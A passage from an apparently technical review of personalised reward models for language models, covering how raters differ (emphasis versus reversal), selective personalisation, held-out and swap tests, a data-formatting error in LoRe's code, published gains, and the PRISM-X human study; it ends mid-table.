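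Participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave several features, most of all length, even though the PRISM researchers had asked the models for 50 words or fewer. On average, a response scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 for each standard deviation of extra length. This effect was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, so it depends on the request as well as the person. Because participants had a median of only six conversations each, Chen and colleagues could not estimate one participant's weight with any precision, though they could establish that participants differ.

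### Personalising only some preferences

Once the features have names, a developer can choose which ones to personalise. Movva and colleagues call this selective personalisation and tested it on the prose feature. They fitted a population model to Community Alignment raters with fewer than 100 annotations. For each of the more active raters, they estimated a personal slope for prose from 1 to 16 conversations, with shrinkage set by the spread of 0.42. They kept every other slope at its population value.

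They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 50%. Personalising this one slope raised AUC on the raters' remaining conversations by up to 1.1%, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those with the sharpest contrast between prose and lists worked better than choosing at random. A developer could therefore ask new users to judge a few pairs built around that contrast.

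The small gain is expected, because a new slope for prose has no effect on pairs where both answers have the same layout. The population model it improves on is also fairly weak. On Community Alignment, the named features reach an AUC of 0.687, while a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained directly on the text, also without rater identities, reaches 0.769.

The main argument for personalising so little is that it gives developers more control. A model that adapts to everything in a person's choices may learn their politics along with their taste in formatting, and then give them answers that confirm what they already believe. It may also reinforce choices that people would rather not make. Adapting to layout preferences carries little risk of this, but adapting to some of the other divisive features carries more. Raters' slopes for spiritual reflections and sustainability varied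 with their political views, so a developer may prefer to leave those slopes at the population value.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that black-box methods, which adapt to a person without showing what they have learned, may predict better. The protection also depends on how well the features are separated. If prose answers in some dataset also tended to be more spiritual, a personal slope for prose could capture part of a preference for spiritual answers. The test covers only one dataset, in which the typical rater has supplied too little data to estimate many personal slopes at once.

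### Three forms of difference

Some raters like prose, and those who dislike it do so to different degrees. Higashi compares three forms that individual differences in general could take.

People may like the same qualities and differ only in how much they care about each one. Some people may instead want the opposite of what most people want. A person may also like a particular item for reasons unrelated to its general qualities.

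Higashi writes these as models of the rating that person k gives to item i:

rating = w_k · f_i + b_k + u_ki.

Here f_i is a list of eight numbers that places item i on dimensions common to everyone, w_k holds person k's weights on those dimensions, b_k is a constant for that person, and u_ki is the person's extra liking for that one item. In the population model, everyone has the same weights and there is no u_ki. The emphasis model multiplies each population weight by a positive number specific to the person, so no weight can change sign. The reversal model allows any weights, and the item-specific model adds u_ki to that.

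Each model includes the simpler ones as special cases, so if allowing reversal doesn't improve predictions, differences in emphasis are probably enough to explain how raters differ. Higashi always tested the models on people left out of the training data. A network took a few of a new person's judgments as input, summarised the person in four numbers, and predicted the rest of their judgments. The ten public datasets, with about 20,000 raters, cover faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Higashi also analysed a separate, smaller set of smell ratings.

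But the emphasis model can imitate a reversal by learning the same dimension twice with opposite signs, much as LoRe can with two basis rewards. This happened with artworks, where the model gave 16% of raters the opposite of the population's preference on abstract art. Higashi therefore added a *sign check*, which estimates each rater's weights directly from that rater's ratings and compares them with the population's.

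### Faces and artworks

For faces, a model that let raters differ only in emphasis predicted ratings almost as well as one that also allowed reversal. Among 2,501 people who rated attractiveness, allowing reversal raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by only 0.001. In a dataset where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, enough to estimate each rater's weights very precisely, the sign check found no one whose weights pointed against the population's overall. Higashi could not explain why the reversal model did slightly better in two face datasets.

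For artworks, by contrast, with 100 ratings from each of about 550 people, letting emphasis vary between raters raised the correlation by 0.123 over the population model, and allowing reversal added another 0.021. Most of the variation between raters (64%) lay along one direction, from abstract to figurative art. The population favoured figurative works overall, but 28% of raters favoured abstract ones.

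These raters were one end of a continuous spread rather than a separate group. The weights formed a single hump centred only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, so those at one end had the opposite sign. A normal distribution with that centre would put 27% of people on the opposite side, by the same calculation that gives 19% for prose in Community Alignment. Higashi also simulated both possibilities. The reversal model gained only 0.005 over the emphasis model when a tenth of raters had flipped preferences. It gained 0.032, which is closer to the real figure, when raters' weights varied continuously.

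The 28% figure describes a single direction of taste. Only 9.6% of the raters had overall weights that pointed against the population's, because someone can prefer abstract art and still agree with other people about everything else. The 28% figure ranged from 24% to 30% with other ways of turning the images into numbers.

Raters can disagree a lot without wanting opposite things. They agreed less about jokes than about anything else except perhaps smells, which few people rated, yet allowing reversal added at most 0.007. The sign check could have missed some reversals, though, because the median rater in its data had judged only about 70 jokes. In one of the two photograph datasets, 29% of raters fell on the opposite side of the main direction, preferring still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and buildings that most people liked. In the other, reversal made no clear difference.

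Higashi tested item-specific liking only on faces, where it worked well for faces in the training data but poorly for unseen ones. In the attractiveness data, its correlation for unseen faces was 0.203, compared with 0.441 for the emphasis model. The item-specific terms had probably absorbed some of what the shared dimensions would otherwise have explained.

### The same artworks with other raters

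Higashi could also check whether the art itself produced the opposite tastes, because 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, had rated 2,345 of the same artworks in a separate study. Of these raters, 3.1% had overall weights opposed to those of their population (9.6% in the original sample). By a simpler count, 7% preferred abstract works (17% in the original sample). Allowing weights to reverse improved the correlation by 0.007, compared with 0.021 in the original sample.

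The smaller sample does not explain the difference. When Higashi cut the original data to 129 raters with about as many ratings each, the benefit of reversal stayed at 0.022. The original raters were mostly European members of the public, so culture, age and recruitment could all have contributed, and so could the different rating scale. Two samples are not enough to separate these explanations.

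The same caution applies to the 18% who prefer prose in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues kept only English conversations, and they checked the spreads using raters with at least 200 annotations. Another group of users could have a different average or spread. Before writing "unlike most people" in a rater's profile, an analyst should re-estimate these figures for the people the rater is being compared with.

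The students also rated fashion and landscapes, which let Higashi test whether some people are contrary about everything. How far a student's weights ran against the population's for art did not predict how far they did so for fashion or landscapes. How closely a student followed the majority was weakly correlated across domains (0.19 to 0.29). Chloe's disagreement with the majority about lists is therefore weak evidence that she disagrees with it about humour.

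Demographic information is also a poor substitute for a rater's choices. In Community Alignment, slopes for prose varied highly significantly with age, education and gender, but with so many choices, even a small difference between group averages would be significant. Higashi found that the four numbers summarising a person's taste in art captured most of the variation in liking for abstract works but contained no information about age and almost none about gender.

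### What each form lets a profile say

Higashi's datasets contain no AI responses, so the split between faces and artworks doesn't show which form of difference is most common in ratings of AI responses. The three forms still require different sentences in a profile.

| Form of difference | The rater's weights | What a profile can say |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Same signs as the population's, different sizes | "Cares more about warmth than most people" |
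| Reversal | Opposite sign on some property | "Wants prose where most people want lists" |
| Item-specific liking | An extra liking for a single item | Nothing that applies to new responses |

An entry such as "cares more about warmth" changes the predicted choice only when warmth conflicts with something else. Suppose one answer is more accurate by one unit and the other is warmer by one unit. A population with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth prefers the accurate answer, while a rater with weights of 1 and 3 prefers the warm one. If the answers differed only in warmth, both would prefer the warmer one. An entry about what a rater emphasizes should therefore name the trade-off, as in "will accept a less thorough answer if it is friendlier".

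A reversal changes predictions even when the two answers differ in nothing else, so it is the most valuable thing to find and the most damaging to get wrong. To identify one, the analyst has to look at the rater's whole slope, not just its deviation from the average. For example, a rater with a slope of −0.17 for prose deviates from the Community Alignment average by 0.20 in favour of prose. This rater minds prose less than most people do but still prefers lists.

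The slope also has to be clearly on the other side of zero. Suppose a rater's own choices give a slope of +0.20 for prose, with a standard error of 0.40. Most people prefer lists, and accounting for that lowers the estimate to −0.07. The probability that this rater really prefers prose is then only 40%. With a standard error of 0.20 it would be 70%, and with 0.10 it would be 96%. Until the evidence is that strong, the profile should describe a weaker preference for lists or leave the subject out.

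A rater's liking for a single item should stay out of their profile unless it proves to be part of a broader preference. If Chloe gives one poem about the sea an unusually high score, she may just like that poem. If she also prefers sea poems in later pairs on other prompts, an analyst can treat the subject as a feature and estimate a slope for it.

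## Testing whether the individual part improves prediction

A model can fit a different deviation for every rater and still predict their next choices no better than a population reward model. To test whether the deviations help, an analyst measures accuracy on held-out choices, first with the deviations removed and then with them swapped between raters.

### Removing and swapping deviations

The test has four steps:

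1. Fit the population weights and all the deviations together on the training pairs, and choose the penalties using separate validation pairs.
2. Measure the full model's accuracy on the test pairs.
3. Set every deviation to zero and measure accuracy on the same pairs again. The drop, if there is one, is what the deviations contribute.
4. Give each rater the deviation of another rater, picked at random, and measure accuracy once more.

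Eldagla and colleagues put all the pairs from one turn of a conversation in either the training set or the test set. A Community Alignment rater who picks one of four responses produces three pairs with the same winner. If two of these pairs were in the training set and the third in the test set, the model could get the third right just by recognising the winner.

Removing the deviations changes accuracy only where a deviation had reversed the predicted choice. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks one of two responses for a randomly drawn user. Suppose 70% of users choose A over B 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose A 40% of the time. A player who doesn't know which user was drawn should always pick A, and will be right 68% of the time. A player who knows can pick B for the second group and be right 74% of the time. If the second group chose A 60%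 of the time instead, knowing the user would not improve accuracy, even though the groups would still differ.

Swapping deviations between raters shows whether they contain information about particular raters, but deviations can contain such information and still be too inaccurate to improve prediction. In the earlier shrinkage example, a rater with 5 informative pairs had a squared error of 0.80 using only their own data and 0.18 with no deviation at all. Using another rater's estimate, also based on 5 pairs, would give an error of about 1.15. The rater's own deviation is more accurate than the other rater's but much less accurate than using none, so an analyst who ran only the swap would wrongly conclude that the deviations were worth using.

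### No gain on Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues applied their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to 200 Community Alignment raters with at least 50 pairs each from English conversations. The median rater had 225 pairs. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis rewards, using five random seeds for each.

The Skywork reward model, with no further training, predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The full models with five or more basis rewards beat it by 3.0 percentage points (±0.4). Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points (±0.19), so the shared weights accounted for the entire gain.

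Those weights also predicted the choices of people outside the training data. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 raters into two halves and fitted weights to each half separately. The first half's shared weights predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, and the second half's own weights predicted 67.2%.

The result of removing the deviations is weak evidence by itself. Tuning had selected a strong penalty, and the fitted individual directions were all close to the shared one, so removing the deviations was bound to make little difference. The researchers therefore repeated the test with nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and found no gain at any of them. Without a penalty, the deviations contributed −0.12 points (±0.24). They also found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

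The test used about 9,000 held-out pairs, so it could have missed a small benefit. If the deviations reversed 5% of the predictions, or about 450, chance alone would typically move accuracy by about 0.24 percentage points. The results make a gain of a full point unlikely, but a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be hard to detect.

LoRe did worse on the same data, even after corrections to its code. It correctly predicted 99.5% of training choices but only about 61% of test choices, 3.2 points below Skywork. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 72.5% in training and 67% in testing, so it had memorised much less. Eldagla and colleagues turned off an option in the LoRe code that pulls the basis rewards towards Skywork's scoring layer. They describe this as most favourable to LoRe, but using the option might have helped, since LoRe finished below Skywork.

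New raters did not benefit either. In another experiment, the researchers fitted the model to 140 raters, froze the shared part, and estimated deviations for 60 new raters. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the new raters' choices. Adding a deviation changed accuracy by −1.2 points (±1.3) when it was estimated from 5 pairs, −1.1 (±1.0) from 10, −0.3 (±0.4) from 25 and −0.5 (±0.3) from 50. These ranges come from only three runs, so the evidence that adding a deviation hurts accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help.

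Part of the loss at 5 pairs may come from the penalty. The published objective averages the prediction loss over pairs but keeps the penalty the same size however many pairs there are. If the adaptation step uses this objective, a newcomer with 5 pairs gets about as much shrinkage as one with 50. Under the weighting rule for shrinkage, the penalty would be ten times as strong at 5 pairs as at 50. With a well-tuned penalty, a deviation estimated from 5 pairs should be close to zero and do little harm.

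### PRISM and the planted preferences

The result was the same on PRISM, with less data per person. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 participants and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per participant. A participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other participant's. With so few pairs per participant, this could mean that participants' tastes hardly differ or that the model could not learn them.

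To check that the method could find individual tastes, the researchers created 60 artificial raters with known tastes. Each liked some of ten properties, such as formatting or creativity, and disliked others. All judged answers from the same pool, and at least two raters disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Across four runs, a rater's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's at predicting that rater's choices. On Community Alignment and PRISM, this gap was about zero.

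The artificial raters' tastes were unusually easy to learn. Their preferences never changed, and the researchers discarded pairs on which a rater had no clear preference. The raters also shared almost no preferences, so individual taste explained nearly all their choices. Even so, the method matched only about half of them to the right planted direction. A fitted direction may predict many of a rater's choices and still be closer to another rater's taste.

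The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers divided raters into two groups with opposite preferences along one chosen direction in the embedding. They removed each pair's existing difference along that direction and added an artificial one. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy was 54% when nothing was added. When the added difference was half as long as a typical real difference between two responses, accuracy rose to 83%, and the method put 99% of raters in the right group.

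This rules out the simplest technical explanation, that 15 pairs can never be enough. But the planted preference was very strong. If real differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two items in a typical pair would have 1/64 of its total length along any one direction. The planted difference was 32 times that and appeared in every pair. The method also only had to learn which of two groups a rater belonged to. The next strength tested was eight times larger, so the experiment doesn't show how weak a taste can be before the method fails to detect it.

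Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may have weaker tastes, or tastes of a different form. All their results depend on one frozen reward model and on deviations that are linear in its internal numbers. If Skywork's representation discards a property that raters disagree about, no choice of weights can recover it.

### How a formatting error passed the held-out test

Testing on held-out data protects against memorisation, but not against a clue that appears in every pair. LoRe's public code put stray punctuation around rejected responses in the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so held-out accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, which only matched Skywork's. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected response, and the code had embedded the missing response as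 an empty pair of brackets.

There were two warning signs. First, people in the small repeat test agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, so a model should not be able to predict 98% of such choices. Second, all of LoRe's basis rewards converged on a single direction, so the model had learned no differences between people even though it appeared to predict each person almost perfectly.

Putting the same text in the chosen and rejected positions, running it through the whole pipeline, and checking whether the model still picked the "chosen" copy would have exposed the error. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the processing. Swapping deviations between raters would also have helped, because a model that relies on punctuation does equally well with any rater's deviation.

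The 98% figure comes from running the released code, whereas the LoRe paper reports 71.0% on PRISM. The LoRe team's private reply, as Eldagla and colleagues describe it, doesn't explain why the same error would produce both figures.

A method that learns individual tastes should usually do better on raters in its training data than on newcomers. But Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for both groups, even though the newcomers supplied only about four examples each. A pooled model's accuracy was 64.0% for raters in the training data and 61.0% for newcomers.

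### Papers that report gains

Several papers report that personalised reward models improve prediction. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of those that report larger improvements. The researchers trained a language model to read a user's past choices, write a persona and scoring criteria for the current request, and then score each answer. They tested it on the filtered PRISM and Chatbot Arena data that Ryan and colleagues prepared.

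The table compares the reported results. "Untrained" means an existing model with no further training on the dataset, and "pooled" means a population reward model. TL;DR is a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The TL;DR results use 150 training pairs per rater. SynthesizeMe, from Ryan and colleagues, writes a persona for each user from their past choices. The results for both SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM come from the P-GenRM experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model.

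| Method | Dataset | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Personalised accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | Same model without deviations | 67% | 67% | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| LoRe, as published | PRISM | Untrained | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 0.8 | 13.0 |
| LoRe, as published | PRISM | Pooled | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.8 | 8.5 |
| LoRe, as published | TL;DR | Pooled | 63.7 ± 1.2 | 66.5 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
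| Variational reward factorization | PRISM | Untrained | 54.8 ± 0.5 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 7.0 |
| Variational reward factorization | PRISM | Pooled | 60.1 ± 0.5 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Variational reward factorization | TL;DR | Pooled | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 62.9 ± 1.1 | 2.0 |
| SynthesizeMe | PRISM, filtered | Untrained | 52.0 ± 0.5 | 54.7 ± 0.9 | 2.7 |
| SynthesizeMe | PRISM, filtered | Pooled | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 62.8 ± 0.9 | −0.4 |
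| P-GenRM | PRISM, filtered | Pooled | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 2.1 |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena, filtered | Pooled | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 5.5 |

The gains use unrounded figures. The ranges are not directly comparable, because Bose and colleagues give standard deviations over 20 random splits and the P-GenRM paper gives standard errors over five runs. Only Eldagla and colleagues report the uncertainty of the difference itself, which is necessary for the comparison.

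Much of the apparent benefit of modeling individual raters depends on the choice of baseline. On PRISM, the variational method beats an untrained model by 7.0 points but a model trained on pooled data by only 1.7, so about three-quarters of the 7.0-point gain can be achieved without information about individual raters. SynthesizeMe's personas improve an untrained judge by 2.7 points, but they don't improve a reward model that has already learned what PRISM participants generally like.

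A personalised model may differ from a pooled baseline in more than its use of rater information. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* compares its method with a pooled model that has a single reward and an ordinary training loss. The personalised model has several basis rewards and a loss that discounts uncertain predictions. With the ordinary loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled baseline, so the rater information helped only in combination with the new loss. Isolating the effect of the rater information would require a pooled model with the same loss and number of basis rewards, or a test that swaps the raters' histories.

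Other teams have had trouble reproducing some of the gains. In the variational paper's rerun of LoRe on PRISM with a smaller language model, LoRe scored 60.0% and the pooled model 60.1%. PAL, the method based on prototype raters, beat a pooled model by 2.4 points in the LoRe paper and by 0.7 in the variational paper, but trailed one by 6.5 in the P-GenRM paper. A third method, variational preference learning, lost to pooled models in all three papers. These experiments used different models and versions of PRISM, and researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own. Even so, a published gain may not carry over to a new setup.

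P-GenRM provides the best evidence that a user's own history matters. When Zhang and colleagues scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM and from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena. This is close to a swap test, and a demanding one, since the substitutes were chosen for their similarity. But this version also did worse than the pooled model on PRISM, so part of the drop came from the other users' preferences being misleading. For a developer, the 2.1-point gain over the pooled model is more relevant.

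Some of those 2.1 points may come from P-GenRM's written reasoning rather than from personal information. P-GenRM reasons before scoring, which it learned partly from examples written by OpenAI's o3, while the pooled baseline produces only a score. Ryan and colleagues' filtering also favoured requests with scope for personalisation, so the benefit on ordinary requests is probably smaller. Running P-GenRM 16 times and adding the views of eight similar users raised accuracy on PRISM to 68.1%, but the researchers did not give the baseline comparable extra computation.

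### Gains depend on how much raters disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight approaches on three datasets, including a pooled reward model and a separate model for each rater. Two datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, were synthetic. In P-SOUPS, the artificial raters have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and a majority vote predicts their choices only 51% to 59% of the time. PersonalLLM uses existing reward models as raters. The third dataset, TL;DR, has human raters, and the researchers kept the five who had judged the most pairs.

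Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, a majority vote already matched each rater's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and nearly all the approaches performed about equally well. The exception, a language model that looked up the rater's three most relevant past choices, did little better than guessing. These results are consistent with Barreto and colleagues, who predict from theory and report from their own experiments that personalisation helps more when raters disagree more.

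The LoRe and variational papers found the same pattern within PersonalLLM. LoRe's reported gain over a pooled model was 7.4 points when each artificial rater followed a single reward model almost entirely, and 2.8 points when the raters' preferences were more alike. The variational method's gains were 4.9 and 1.9 points. These raters are perfectly consistent, so the gains show what is possible without occasion noise.

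Dong and colleagues' result for TL;DR seems to conflict with the gains of 2 to 3 points in the table. The amount of data may explain some of the difference. LoRe's gain over the pooled model was 5.6 points with 100 training pairs per rater and 2.8 with 150. If the gain came mainly from learning each person's taste, more data per person should have increased it. Instead, the gain halved, because the pooled model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9. LoRe's advantage may therefore have come largely from making better use of scarce data about shared preferences.

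Personalisation can also harm a reward model in ways that preference accuracy does not measure. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose reward model separately for each rater. On the two synthetic datasets, this improved preference prediction but lowered scores on a standard test of safety and reasoning by as much as 20%. On TL;DR, where there was little individual taste to learn, preference accuracy and test scores both stayed about the same.

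### Why one feature can help when whole directions do not

Two results on Community Alignment differ but can both be correct. Movva and colleagues improved AUC by up to 1.1% by adding a personal slope for prose versus lists, while Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from individual deviations that could in principle include the same preference.

First, the possible gain in accuracy is small. The earlier estimates imply that on pairs comparing prose with a list, the average rater favours the list by 1.05 points of reward, with a spread between raters of 1.2. If the two answers differ in no other way, knowing every rater's slope exactly would raise accuracy on these pairs by about 5.5 percentage points, because only the 19% of raters who prefer prose would get a different prediction, and many of them prefer it only slightly. If one pair in eight has this contrast, the gain across all pairs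 is about 0.7 percentage points. A model that recovered a third of that gain would improve accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, too little for the test on Community Alignment to detect.

A model that personalises every property adds estimation error even on the properties where raters agree. If raters differ on only one of eight properties, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and a rater has 16 informative pairs for each property, personalising only the property on which they differ lowers the squared error from 0.18 without personalisation to 0.10, as in the earlier shrinkage example.

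If the analyst personalises all eight properties with one penalty, that penalty has to suit both the divisive property and the seven others. The best setting lowers the total error only to 0.16, about a fifth of the improvement. With no penalty, the error rises to 2. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much raters differed on each property before choosing one to personalise.

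The example exaggerates the problem for Reward Basis Decomposition, which learns its basis from all the raters and could include a direction for layout. The model with a single basis reward could not separate layout in this way, because a rater's deviation could only strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared preference as a whole. Models with more basis rewards could separate it, but they had to learn both the useful direction and the shared preference from 200 raters' choices.

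The two studies also used different metrics. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, but AUC can improve when a model becomes more confident about the right pairs. Allowing for Ana's taste for lists, for example, could raise AUC without changing accuracy. The variational method shows a similar contrast on PRISM. Its accuracy was 1.7 points higher than the pooled model's, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. Some of that improvement may have come from correcting the pooled model's overconfidence, which does not require knowing who the rater is.

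The population models also differed. Unlike Movva and colleagues' named features, Skywork's representation includes the prompt and the full text, so it may already capture when people want prose. If some raters ask for more emails and stories than others, part of the apparent personal taste for prose in the simpler model comes from differences in what they request.

A person's taste may also depend on the request. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) give the example of a rater who chose step-by-step instructions for lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. Averaging the two choices would suggest no preference about layout. They prove, under certain assumptions, that pooling such conflicting preferences causes an error that more data cannot remove. Their method stores a separate set of preferred attributes for each past prompt and, for a new prompt, uses the set from the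 most similar past one.

The lasagne example is weak evidence of individual taste because most people probably want a recipe in steps, and two choices could differ by chance. To test whether a rater's taste depends on the type of request, an analyst can give each rater one deviation for instructions and another for advice, then replace both with the rater's average deviation. If accuracy on new prompts drops by more than changes in the population's preferences between request types can explain, the rater's taste does depend on the type of request.

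## Testing personalised models on the people they were fitted to

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts choices between existing responses, but not whether people prefer talking to an assistant trained on their own past choices. PRISM-X, a 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, tested this with the original PRISM participants. According to Chen and colleagues, using an individual's data gave only marginal gains over using pooled data.

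### Four models, compared blind

In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 participants, born in 52 countries, came back almost two years after giving their first ratings. Each had four rounds of conversation, one on any topic and the others on emotional wellbeing, values and a controversial topic. In each round, four unnamed models replied to the same opening message, and the participant chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

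The *generic* model had no extra training and no information about the participant. For the *pooled* model, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the PRISM choices without saying who had made them. They trained the *personal* model from the same starting point with the same settings, but used Li and colleagues' method, which gives each rater an embedding. The *prompted* model had no extra training, but its instructions described the participant. Some versions gave only demographics, while others added the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile written by GPT-4o. The researchers instructed all four models to answer in about 50 words.

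### Most of the gain is shared

Participants chose the personal model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. Ratings after the full conversation followed the same order. Compared with the generic model, the personal model scored 5.78 points higher (95% interval 4.47 to 7.10), the pooled model 4.33 points higher (3.00 to 5.65) and the prompted model 3.61 points lower (2.30 to 4.93).

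The personal model beat the pooled one by 1.46 points out of 100, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. That is small compared with the typical gap of about 22 points between a single rating and the value the researchers' regression predicted.

If the pooled model's gain represents the shared part, 75% of the personal model's advantage over the generic model was shared and 25% was personal. The split depends on the measure, with the personal part at about 30% for first choices, calculated on log-odds, and 11% for which model people ranked first after the conversation.

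The table compares the personal and pooled models on the main measures. The corrected p-values account for comparisons between several pairs of models.

| Measure | Personal minus pooled | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply (log-odds) | 0.11 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation (log-odds) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Full ranking (log-odds) | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
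| Preference rating | 1.46 points | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| How engaging the conversation was | 1.77 points | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| How personalised the model seemed | 1.45 points | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Weekly payment | $0.10 | 0.043 | 0.052 |

Every estimate favours the personal model, but only those for the three ratings pass the usual 5% significance threshold after correction. The same people gave all three ratings at the same moment, and their answers were correlated, so these results are not three separate confirmations. The rankings give weaker support, with the personal model expected to beat the pooled one in 51% of head-to-head comparisons (49% to 53%).

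People seem to call a reply personalised largely because they like it, so asking them whether a model feels personalised doesn't help to separate individual taste from shared quality judgments. In 79.4% of trials, participants chose the same opening reply as their favourite and as the most personalised. They also found the pooled model more personalised than the prompted one, although only the prompted one had their details.

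Even the 25% may not all reflect individual taste. The personal model had extra trainable parts and a different training objective, which might have improved its replies for everyone. A wrong-user control, in which participants talk to a model with someone else's embedding, would distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. When Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of swap in predicting PRISM choices, a participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than someone else's.

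The split might also understate individual taste, because the pooled model was trained on the same people's prompts as well as their choices. PRISM-X suggests that if participants returned with the same topics and writing style, the pooled model may already have adapted to them without being given their identities.

### The gap depends on how the analysis treats failures

Technical errors affected 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. A failed opening reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points, so how these failures are handled matters a great deal for a gap of 1.46 points. The researchers reran their analysis handling the failures in several ways, and the last column here shows the difference between the two estimates.

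| Treatment of failures | Pooled over generic | Personal over generic | Personal over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26 | 6.30 | 4.04 |
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| Leave out the failed conversations | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.90 |
| Leave out every round with a failure | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.68 |
| Leave out every participant with a failure | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.41 |

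The researchers conclude that their main findings are robust. This is true of the large gap between the tuned models and the generic one, but not of the small gap between the two tuned models. The standard errors are similar throughout, so none of the last three gaps would be statistically significant. Leaving out failures also has a drawback, because later failures were more common in longer conversations, which may also be the ones people enjoyed. Still, on the only ratings that gave significant results, the personal share could be as low as 7%.

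Excluding rounds with any failure changes the first-choice result less. In the remaining rounds, the personal model's odds of being the favourite were still about 1.12 times the pooled model's, as in the main analysis.

### Longer replies win

Both tuned models wrote opening replies of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters over the generic model would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage.

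The next table shows each model's advantage over the generic one before and after the researchers adjusted for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Pooled | Personal | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply, odds ratio | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Ranked first, odds ratio | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating, points | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

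The personal model keeps a significant lead over the generic model on all three measures, which the researchers take as evidence that individual personalisation does more than lengthen replies. But this comparison includes the shared gain. The personal model's lead over the pooled model disappears for the top rank and halves to about 0.7 points in the ratings. It stays the same only for opening replies, as expected, because the two models' opening replies were equally long.

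Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in preference. A longer reply may contain more useful information, and people talk more to a model they like, which lengthens the conversation. The opening replies avoid the second problem because their length was fixed before the participant could respond.

### Old choices, short answers and a small model

Participants' tastes may have changed between 2023 and 2025. The share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% in that time, but what participants said they wanted changed much less. When shown their 2023 statements, 92% agreed that these still represented them. Just under half edited their statements when invited to, usually lightly. Only one of the 20 themes in the statements, the wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

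These are stated preferences, though, and the personal model learned from choices. If individual tastes in actual replies drifted while common preferences stayed the same, the delay would have reduced only the personal part. A test a week after training might therefore find a larger gap.

The limit of about 50 words also puts personalised models at a disadvantage. The median response in Chen and colleagues' PRISM sample was 57 words, and replies in the test were about as short, so participants' differing tastes in length had little effect in either the sample or the test. People also disagree about layout, but a three-sentence reply has little of it.

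The use of a small model also limits the result. A frontier assistant already has extensive training on human preferences, so it may gain less from PRISM's pooled choices, and it may make better use of personal information. The sample is also limited. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the original participants all came from one crowdworking platform and were disproportionately White, educated and Western. The people who returned had a similar profile.

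### Why the written profiles did badly

Results in the appendix suggest that the prompted model did worse because of its size, although the researchers say that adding information about the user to the prompt hurt it. The model came in four versions, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and either demographics alone or the full written profile. The larger model's ratings were 6.0 points lower (3.2 to 8.8). Using demographics alone instead of the full profile made a difference of 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

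| Version of the prompted model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, written profile | 58 |
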